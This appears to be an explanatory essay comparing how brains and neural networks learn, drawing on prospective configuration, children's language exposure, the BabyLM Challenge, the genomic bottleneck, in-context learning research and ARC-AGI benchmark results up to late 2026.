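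Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell.

A small network can represent this. One input, the sight of the river, leads to one middle neuron, which leads to two outputs, one for sound and one for smell. All three connections have a strength of 1 and the input is 1, so both outputs are 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation weakens the connection to the sound output, but it also weakens the connection from the river to the middle neuron, which the smell output depends on. With a step size of 0.2, both connections fall to 0.8, so the smell output also falls to 0.8.

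In prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles at the activity that makes the total squared mismatch in the network as small as possible, which here is ⅔. At that level the smell output would be too low, so the network strengthens the connection to smell while weakening the other two. With a step size of 0.5, which corrects the sound by about the same amount, the results are:

| | Correct output | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
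|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smell | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Both methods damage the expectation of salmon, but prospective configuration damages it only about a third as much.

Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger networks. They trained matched networks with each method, using the best step size for each, on tasks meant to resemble an animal's situation:

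- The networks classified pictures of clothing with an update after every single picture, or with only a few training pictures.
- They alternated between two tasks, each with five types of clothing. Prospective configuration forgot less of one task while learning the other, and relearned faster.
- They had to adapt when the researchers regularly shuffled some of the labels. The advantage was especially large here.
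- They learned which actions earned rewards in three standard control problems.

The method also reproduced some puzzling human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later they felt the "blue" force against a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. In Song and colleagues' simulation, settling reactivated the neuron for the blue context, so the network learned about blue without seeing it, which a network trained with backpropagation didn't do.

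This is good evidence that backpropagation is not the best possible method for learning from one example at a time. It is weaker evidence about the brain, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The networks were also tiny compared with language models. The advantage was smaller when backpropagation averaged its corrections over many examples, which is how engineers normally use it. Settling takes extra computation, although Song and colleagues cite later work that reduces it. Their networks also started with matching forward and backward connections, which stay matched because both change by equal amounts. A brain would first have to make them match.

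### Better at compression, per example or overall?

The claim that backpropagation is good at compression is well supported. If a trillion-parameter model has a hundredth as many connections as a brain and can hold 100 to 3,600 times as much as a person remembers, it holds 10,000 to 360,000 times as much per connection. But this compression takes a lot of experience, since the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had to see each fact many times to store it so densely. We don't know whether backpropagation also compresses better than the brain could, because a fair test would need a brain with few synapses and thousands of lifetimes of experience.

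The claim that backpropagation learns more from each example has little support. Hinton himself now credits the brain with that strength, and Song and colleagues show that another method can do better than backpropagation on small tasks. Kim and colleagues' work suggests that backpropagation has room to improve, but the size of the remaining gap between children and models depends on how much data each needs.

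"Better overall" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how scarce connections, examples and computation are. A company with trillions of tokens and a data centre has good reason to choose backpropagation, but an animal that has to learn from one poisonous berry needs a different algorithm. Hinton's third step is therefore too strong if it means that digital networks have the better algorithm in general. His conclusion could still be true, because a network that learns less from each example could surpass people if it had enough extra examples.

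## How much experience does each need to learn from scratch?

Children learn to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. A person who read nonstop for 80 years would get through 10 billion tokens, but real people hear and read far less.

### Words heard and words read

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child who hears very little language gets about a tenth of that. A child who hears 640,000 words a month reaches 100 million at 13. A 20-year-old who grew up in a talkative home and also read two or three books a week for many years may have taken in 400 million words.

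Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens correspond to about 11.6 trillion English words:

| Person | Words heard or read | Kimi K2's training text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 1,900,000 |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 190,000 |
| 13-year-old who hears 640,000 words a month | 100 million | 116,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 29,000 |

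Frank found that GPT-3 and Chinchilla were trained on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person receives. Developers have used more text since then. Alibaba trained Qwen3, another open model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Kimi K2.

These multiples do not measure how much text a network needs to learn what a child learns, because Kimi K2 also learned to program, write in many languages and answer questions on subjects no five-year-old has heard of. Frank points out that researchers also test children and models differently, usually giving children simple tasks with plenty of help and giving models hard ones. Frank still expects a gap under fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having read far less.

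### Training a network on a child's share of words

A more direct approach is to give a network as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. They may choose their own text or use a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia articles in simple English. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), who organised the first round, say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children need fewer than 100 million words.

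Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that 2024 entries did better the more computation they used, and that no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

The tests cover several abilities:

- **Grammar.** A test called BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
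- **Reading.** Tasks from the GLUE collections ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The model gets some fine-tuning for each task.
- **Knowledge and memory.** The model has to choose statements that fit everyday knowledge, and keep track of what is in each of several boxes as objects go in and out.
- **New words.** The model inflects an invented verb. The past tense of "veed" might be "veeded", "ved" or "vode", and the score depends on how well the model's preferences match people's.
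- **Likeness to people.** Researchers check whether the words that a model finds hard to predict are the ones that slow human readers down, and whether it learns words in a similar order to children.

The 2026 tests, listed in the entry *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), keep most of these and add a set of questions on physical common sense.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from November 2025, when teams submitted 32 models. On BLiMP, a grammar test in which the model chooses between two sentences, some entries trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which belongs to a family trained on trillions of tokens. A network can therefore learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests from about as many words as a child encounters, without any built-in rules of grammar.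 However, choosing between two sentences is easier than holding a conversation.

The average scores on the language tasks show how hard further progress has been:

| Word limit | Winning entry | Score | Best baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |

Both baselines were versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which learns to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. The winner in the 10-million-word category also filled in hidden tokens, concentrating on those it found hardest to predict. Nobody beat GPT-BERT in the larger category. Its score rose by less than six points with ten times as much text, so more text alone would improve these networks only slowly.

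Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, as a teacher might, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changing the network's design or training task worked better. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a researcher who had competed the year before was more hopeful about borrowing from how children learn, and also recommended recombining a small body of text in new ways.

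### What these networks still lack

On reading, the entries did worse than both people and the large Llama model. On everyday knowledge, they scored within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which networks trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

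Such networks also cannot reliably learn from examples in their input. The organisers had hoped to replace the fine-tuned tests with prompts, but gave up because the networks could not learn from prompts well enough. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times what a child hears. Frank notes that a child who has heard far less language can pick up the rules of a new board game at school. So the quick learning that Hinton's fourth step relies on appears in models only after they have been trained on much more language than any child hears.

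Scores on grammar rose steadily as the networks read more, but scores on past tenses of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words before they began to climb. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been memorising or overapplying patterns before they learned the general rule.

### What a child sees

Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. His estimate, which he has given in talks since 2024, starts with a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries one byte per second:

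16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Kimi K2's training text, at about four bytes per token, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure, a four-year-old has received twice as much data through the eyes alone as the model has in training. An earlier version of LeCun's estimate assumed ten bytes per fibre, which makes the child's total ten times as large.

One counterargument is that most of those bytes are redundant. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child of that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a learner can discover structure only in data that is partly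 predictable. That is a reason to value video for training, but it doesn't make a byte of video worth as much as a byte of text.

Blind children are a better test of whether sight explains how quickly people learn language. They receive none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they learn to speak. In 2024 Erin Campbell and colleagues reported on the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth. The children were about half a year behind sighted children on average, with a lot of variation, but they learned similar kinds of words. Sight apparently speeds up early word learning, but it cannot account for a factor of 100,000. Blind children still touch, hear and move, so their case doesn't show how much the body as a whole contributes.

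BabyLM offers some evidence on whether adding images helps. Entrants could train on captioned pictures, but none of these entries beat the organisers' baselines, according to Choshen and colleagues. This is weak evidence against LeCun, because few teams tried it, with just one such entry in 2025, and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for watching someone pour milk while they talk about it.

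### What a child does

Children also influence what they hear. This plays a large part in a theory by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues, which Neuroscience News describes in *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI*. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* explains that a baby who points at a dog, crawls towards it or makes a noise prompts someone to say something about it. The child therefore hears the word when it is most useful.

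Frank adds that adults simplify their speech for children, and that text quality matters for models too. Small networks have become surprisingly competent after training on stories that a larger model wrote using a young child's vocabulary.

In the 2025 BabyLM round, entrants could have a larger model comment on what their network wrote, as a parent might. The winning entry used a Llama model to grade its network's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. That entry slightly beat the baseline for interactive training, but no interactive entry beat the best networks trained only on text. Interaction may help children more because their teachers can see what the children are looking at, but nobody has shown that it closes much of the gap for a network.

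### Evolution as pretraining

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a network usually starts with random parameters, so one could say that the child has already been pretrained. Frank describes two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or their brains may be structured to acquire such knowledge quickly.

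The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that whatever evolution passes on must fit into the genome, a limit he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

A full wiring diagram of the brain would need much more information than the genome can hold. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion) ≈ 36 bits. Listing the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 36 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would need 17,000 genomes.

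The genome of *C. elegans*, a small worm that biologists often study, is large enough to hold a full list of the worm's neural connections. The worm's 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses, and listing their targets takes roughly 63,000 bits. The genome holds about 200 million bits, and the wiring is much the same from one worm to the next.

The human genome must instead contain compact rules, such as which types of cell connect to which and how synapses change with experience. One such rule can apply to billions of neurons. Evolution cannot have given children anything like a trained model's trillion separate parameters, but the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits are still about six times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers from a lifetime. That leaves room for a good deal of useful guidance, even though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

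How this affects Hinton's argument depends on what the rules do. If they mainly prepare a child for faces, objects and speech, the child starts with knowledge that an untrained network lacks, so comparing the two is unfair. If they mainly describe a good way to learn, they are the brain's learning algorithm, and the fact that it evolved is no reason to discount it.

Engineers have tried a crude equivalent of inherited rules, which they call pre-pretraining. Before a network sees any language, they train it on artificial patterns, such as strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close. They hope the network learns to keep track of nested structure, which language also has. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks with 336 million parameters. Pre-pretraining helped when the network then read only 50 or 100 million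 tokens of real text, about as much language as a child gets, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. This is what one would expect if built-in guidance matters most to a learner with little experience.

The benefit also depended on not counting the extra computation used for the artificial patterns. When that computation counted toward a fixed limit, rereading the same 100 million tokens worked better. Leaving it out is fairer when comparing the networks with a child, since evolution did its work before the child was born. But the networks gradually forgot the artificial patterns once they started on real text, whereas a brain presumably keeps its inherited rules.

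### Making networks need less text

Kim and colleagues trained their networks on only 200 million tokens. Their estimate of a fivefold saving in text assumes an unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size. The best system they built averaged the predictions of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75.

The final network need not be as large as the group. In one experiment, a group of eight networks generated text, and a single network was trained on a mixture of that text and the original. The single network was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the group's improvement.

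Kim and colleagues also applied similar methods to a Llama model that had finished its main training and was being trained further on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one copy trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They reported a 17.5-fold reduction in data. Part of that came from replacing poorly chosen training settings, and the model wasn't learning from scratch.

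Others have since gone further:

- Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving. A group of networks with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard network learns from a billion.
- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model write 32 additions to each document. Rephrasing the document saved a factor of 1.48. Inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next, which turned it into one very long document, saved 1.80.

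The additions in the second study came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which had learned from a huge amount of text. Some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller student network, which would then have learned from more than its 200 million tokens. The group argues that this doesn't fully explain the improvement, partly because more capable student networks gained more from the additions.

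Such savings may shrink in larger models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. They replaced the amount of text in the usual formula for a model's loss with

effective tokens = *D* + *η* × *D′*

where *D* is the number of fresh tokens, *D′* the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and *η* a value between 0 and 1. The more often a network repeats its text, the lower *η* becomes, so there is a ceiling on what repetition can achieve. For a network with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens for each, their fitted formula puts the ceiling at about five times the original text. With 7 billion parameters it is about 2.5 times, and with a trillion only 1.2 times. The largest network they trained had 600 million parameters, so the last figure is little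 more than a guess. Kim and colleagues' own projections, which include averaging several networks, suggest instead that the savings persist as the amount of text grows.

A tenfold saving would reduce the 116,000-fold difference between Kimi K2 and a 13-year-old to about 12,000. These methods need less data because they spend more computation on each token, and the brain may do the same. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a 13-year-old's brain has done about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for every word heard. Training Kimi K2 took about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations per word. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, but even if only 1% of it did, the child would still have used more than 100 times as much computation per word. Children could therefore need fewer words partly because their brains do more computation for each one, whichever algorithm they use.

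### Sutskever's claim that people generalise better

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. One of his examples was a model that fixes a bug in a program by creating a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

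He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years. But he thought mathematics and programming were too recent for evolution to explain how people learn them. If people learn even those reliably and from few examples, he argued, they may "have just better machine learning, period". This contradicts the third step of Hinton's argument.

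One reply is that a new subject can rely on old abilities. Programming involves planning, language and keeping track of things that change, and evolution could have improved all of these. But this doesn't explain why abilities that evolved for hunting and gossip work so well on software.

Sutskever compared people with models as developers currently train them. Frank wrote in 2023 that making networks learn from less data "has not been a priority", and when researchers did make it one, they found ways to cut the data needed by a factor of two to ten within about a year. The brain may also do far more computation per example, and Sutskever himself said that neurons might compute more than we think. So people do learn from fewer examples, but that does not show that digital networks never could. Sutskever told Patel that there is probably a way to make machines learn as people do, and he is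 trying to build a superintelligence that would learn each job after its release.

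## How quickly does a trained model learn something new?

Hinton's fourth step compares an adult with a model that has already been trained, so neither starts from scratch. An adult who picks up a card game in ten minutes, for example, has had decades of practice with rules, turns and numbers. Hinton said that people had seemed to have "some kind of magic", but that a large language model "can learn new tasks extremely quickly", as quoted by GAI.T, a.k.a. Chonkko. The comparison is reasonable, but the model has been trained on far more text than the adult has read, and the adult has seen, touched and done far more, so a test has to use material that is new to both.

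### Learning from a prompt

Until 2020 researchers mostly taught language models new tasks by fine-tuning them on thousands of examples. That year Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put a few examples in the model's input instead and left its parameters alone. Here is a small prompt of that kind, with an invented rule:

> plum chair iron → iron plum
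>
> river spoon cloud → cloud river
>
> lamp goose brick →

The rule is to write the last word, then the first, and drop the middle one. If the model has picked up this rule, it gives "brick" a high probability as the next token. Once "brick" is part of the text, it gives "lamp" a high probability. Most people would also learn the rule from two examples.

Examples helped GPT-3 much more on some tasks than on others. When it had to recover a word after someone had inserted random punctuation and spaces between the letters, it got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. But it could hardly ever spell a word backwards, however many examples it was given, while a child can do that after seeing one. Part of the reason is that a model receives tokens, not letters. Larger models also gained more from examples than smaller ones did, which made researchers want to know how the network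 used the examples.

### How a network learns with fixed parameters

The simplest account is that the network copies patterns from earlier in the text. A transformer divides the attention in each layer among several units called heads, each of which brings in a different kind of information from other tokens. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied a pair of heads that work together. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later mentions "Ada" again:

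1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" now carries the information that it followed "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer matches the current token against those records and finds "Quill".
3. That head raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues called the second one an induction head. Some of these heads also match tokens that are only similar, which could let a model continue a pattern it has never seen word for word. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. Single-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such jump. Removing the heads from small models destroyed much of their in-context learning. For large models,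 the researchers showed only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that larger models rely more on other heads, which represent the task as a whole, although many of those start out as induction heads.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer can perform a form of gradient descent as it reads. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance against its slope, as in the earlier three-parameter network. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the task is to find the partner of 4. An ordinary learner could look for a number *w* such that the output is *w* times the input. If *w* starts at 0 and the error is half the sum of the squared gaps, the error's slope is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. A step size of 0.2 moves *w* to 3, so the answer is 3 × 4 = 12.

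An attention head can get the same answer without ever computing *w*. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, multiplies the result by the example's output, and adds everything up:

0.2 × (1 × 4 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 6) = 0.2 × 60 = 12

Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand which parameters would make a simplified attention layer do this. They then trained small transformers on similar problems and found that training arrived at nearly the same solution. It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected that a gradient step computed over all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, whereas a language model's answers often change with the order.

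Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) gave a third account, in which the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows. A prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Adding Turkey and Ankara leaves only the capital. The model already knew the geography, and the examples narrowed down which part of that knowledge to use. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text that switched between hidden patterns. The networks could then identify a pattern from a few examples, but they failed on patterns that had not been in their training.

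These accounts can all be partly true, since a network might use copying to carry out inference. In each of them, backpropagation during pretraining produced the mechanism that later learns quickly from a prompt. This quick learning therefore gives little support to Hinton's third step, which was about backpropagation itself.

### Learning a task or recognising it

If Xie's account were complete, the fourth step would be much weaker, because recognizing a familiar task differs from learning a new one. Several experiments distinguish the two by changing the answers in the examples.

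Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples of ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, but chose the labels at random. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy was only slightly lower than with correct labels. The models could not have learned how to match reviews to labels from random examples. They had apparently learned from the prompt what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed, then used what they already knew to choose among those answers.

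Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google went further in 2023 by reversing the labels in the examples, so that every glowing review was marked "negative". Small models mostly kept using the words in their normal sense. The largest models followed the examples, so they did much worse than guessing when scored against the true labels. The large models also did better than small ones when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can connect with the reviews only by learning from the examples.

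Jane Pan and colleagues (2023) compared random labels with meaningless ones and reached a similar conclusion. Even small models could recognise a task, and they got little better at it with size or more examples. Larger models could also learn new connections, and they improved with more examples. In 2024 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested reversed labels with hundreds of examples in a single prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than with ordinary labels at first, but almost as well once it had enough examples. A large model can therefore learn a task that contradicts its training, but it needs more examples than for one that agrees with it.

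None of these studies tested people, but Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They used an invented language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. After 14 examples, people had to interpret new and longer phrases, and they got about 81% exactly right. GPT-4, the model that had impressed Hinton, failed between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the task. People clearly still had an advantage on this kind of material.

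A much smaller network did about as well as the people after Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of similar invented languages, each with different meanings for the words. This training gave it practice at learning such languages. GPT-4's difficulty therefore came from what it had practised, not from a limit on what neural networks can do.

### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and almost no text in it exists online. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used it to test how well models can learn a language from a book. Their materials were a grammar of several hundred pages by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations. They gave models as much of this material as would fit in the input and asked them to translate new sentences to and from Kalamang. One person with some training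 in linguistics learned from the same materials and translated the same sentences.

The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters they shared with a correct one:

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

A few months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in all the material, about 250,000 tokens, at once. In Google's tests it translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner, but was clearly worse at translating into English. It needed only minutes, while the person had needed many hours. This was the first good direct evidence for Hinton's fourth step, and it came from a task much like ordinary study.

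Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) then asked which parts of the book had helped. They separated the example sentences and their translations from the explanations of grammar, and gave models one or the other. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Fine-tuning a small translation program on the same sentences worked about as well as giving a large model the book. The explanations helped models with some other tasks, such as labelling the grammatical parts of a sentence.

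So Gemini probably learned much less from the grammar book's explanations than Google's result suggests. It learned from a few hundred translated sentences and a word list, which is still quick learning. We don't know whether the human learner got more out of the explanations, because nobody gave a person only the examples. One learner is also too few to show how people in general would do.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

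François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for defining intelligence as learning speed. He called this "skill-acquisition efficiency", measured over a range of tasks and adjusted for the knowledge and experience the system started with. A chess program that has played millions of games may be highly skilled without being intelligent in this sense, because it needed so much practice. If two learners reach the same level on tasks that are new to both, the one that needed less experience and less built-in help is more intelligent.

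This fits Hinton's fourth step, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can correct a score for the trillions of tokens of text the model was trained on. Chollet therefore designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that training on text should not help solve. They rely only on concepts that young children understand, such as objects, simple geometry and counting.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. In the first pair of an easy invented puzzle, a red square in the middle of the grid drops to the bottom of its column. In the second pair, a blue square rises to the top. In the third, two red squares in the same column drop and stack at the bottom. The test grid has three red squares in one column and two blue ones in another. The solver should stack the red squares at the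 bottom and the blue ones at the top, although no example had more than one blue square. Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids as large as 30 by 30.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle. The winner of the first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models without any extra method did badly and still do. In 2024 the best competitor reached 53.5% with test-time training, which fine-tunes the network on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

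In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and can therefore propose a rule, check it against each example and try another if that rule fails. It still learns the puzzle without changing its parameters, but it does much more with the examples than GPT-3 did in a single pass over them.

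ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation had tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

These scores may overstate how quickly the models learn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers' models have had heavy practice on ARC puzzles, intentionally or not. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither those colours nor ARC. A very small network can also solve some of the puzzles after specialised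 training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine things the player worked out in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Most of the games are private and deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so practising on the public games shouldn't help much.

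The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needs, regardless of how much it computes between moves.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at candidate games. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used the second-best player's count, but found that a single lucky run could set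 the baseline.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, but this only means that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, the number who finished ranged from 2 out of 14 to 10 out of 10. The foundation's figures for all 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder. A forum user called momom2 complained that contrasting "100% human-solvable" with scores below 1% for AI was "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis to get the result one wants. The complaint is partly fair, since the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck and a typical person would score well below 100%.

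The same flaw would make a high score by a model more impressive, but no model had one in March 2026. The best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In May the foundation reviewed 160 recorded games by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that one way the models failed was by mistaking an unfamiliar game for one they already knew. The experiments with random labels had shown the same weakness in much smaller models, which recognised a known task when they should have been learning a new one.

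Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, with developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
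| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Either exploring an unknown game is a separate ability from solving static puzzles, or some of the ARC-AGI-2 scores came from practice on similar puzzles.

### What the two setups measure

In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other setup, which OpenAI had pushed for, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The Decoder reports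 that Chollet accepted the settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them.

The second setup seems better for a comparison with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier and didn't have to start each move from a page of notes. The foundation keeps the standard setup because it treats all developers alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage without special features. That is reasonable, but doing without those features depends more on how the model manages its memory than on how fast it learns. GPT-6 Astra's results support this. With the memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning the testers asked for, while in the standard setup its score varied from 17.5% to 62.7%.

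The memory features contain no game strategy written by developers. The foundation had found that such strategies were a problem in early tests, where a program designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that also had to learn each game as it played. It tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running offline for nine hours on a single graphics card with a compressed open model.

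### Actions and money

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed comparison with people. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game.

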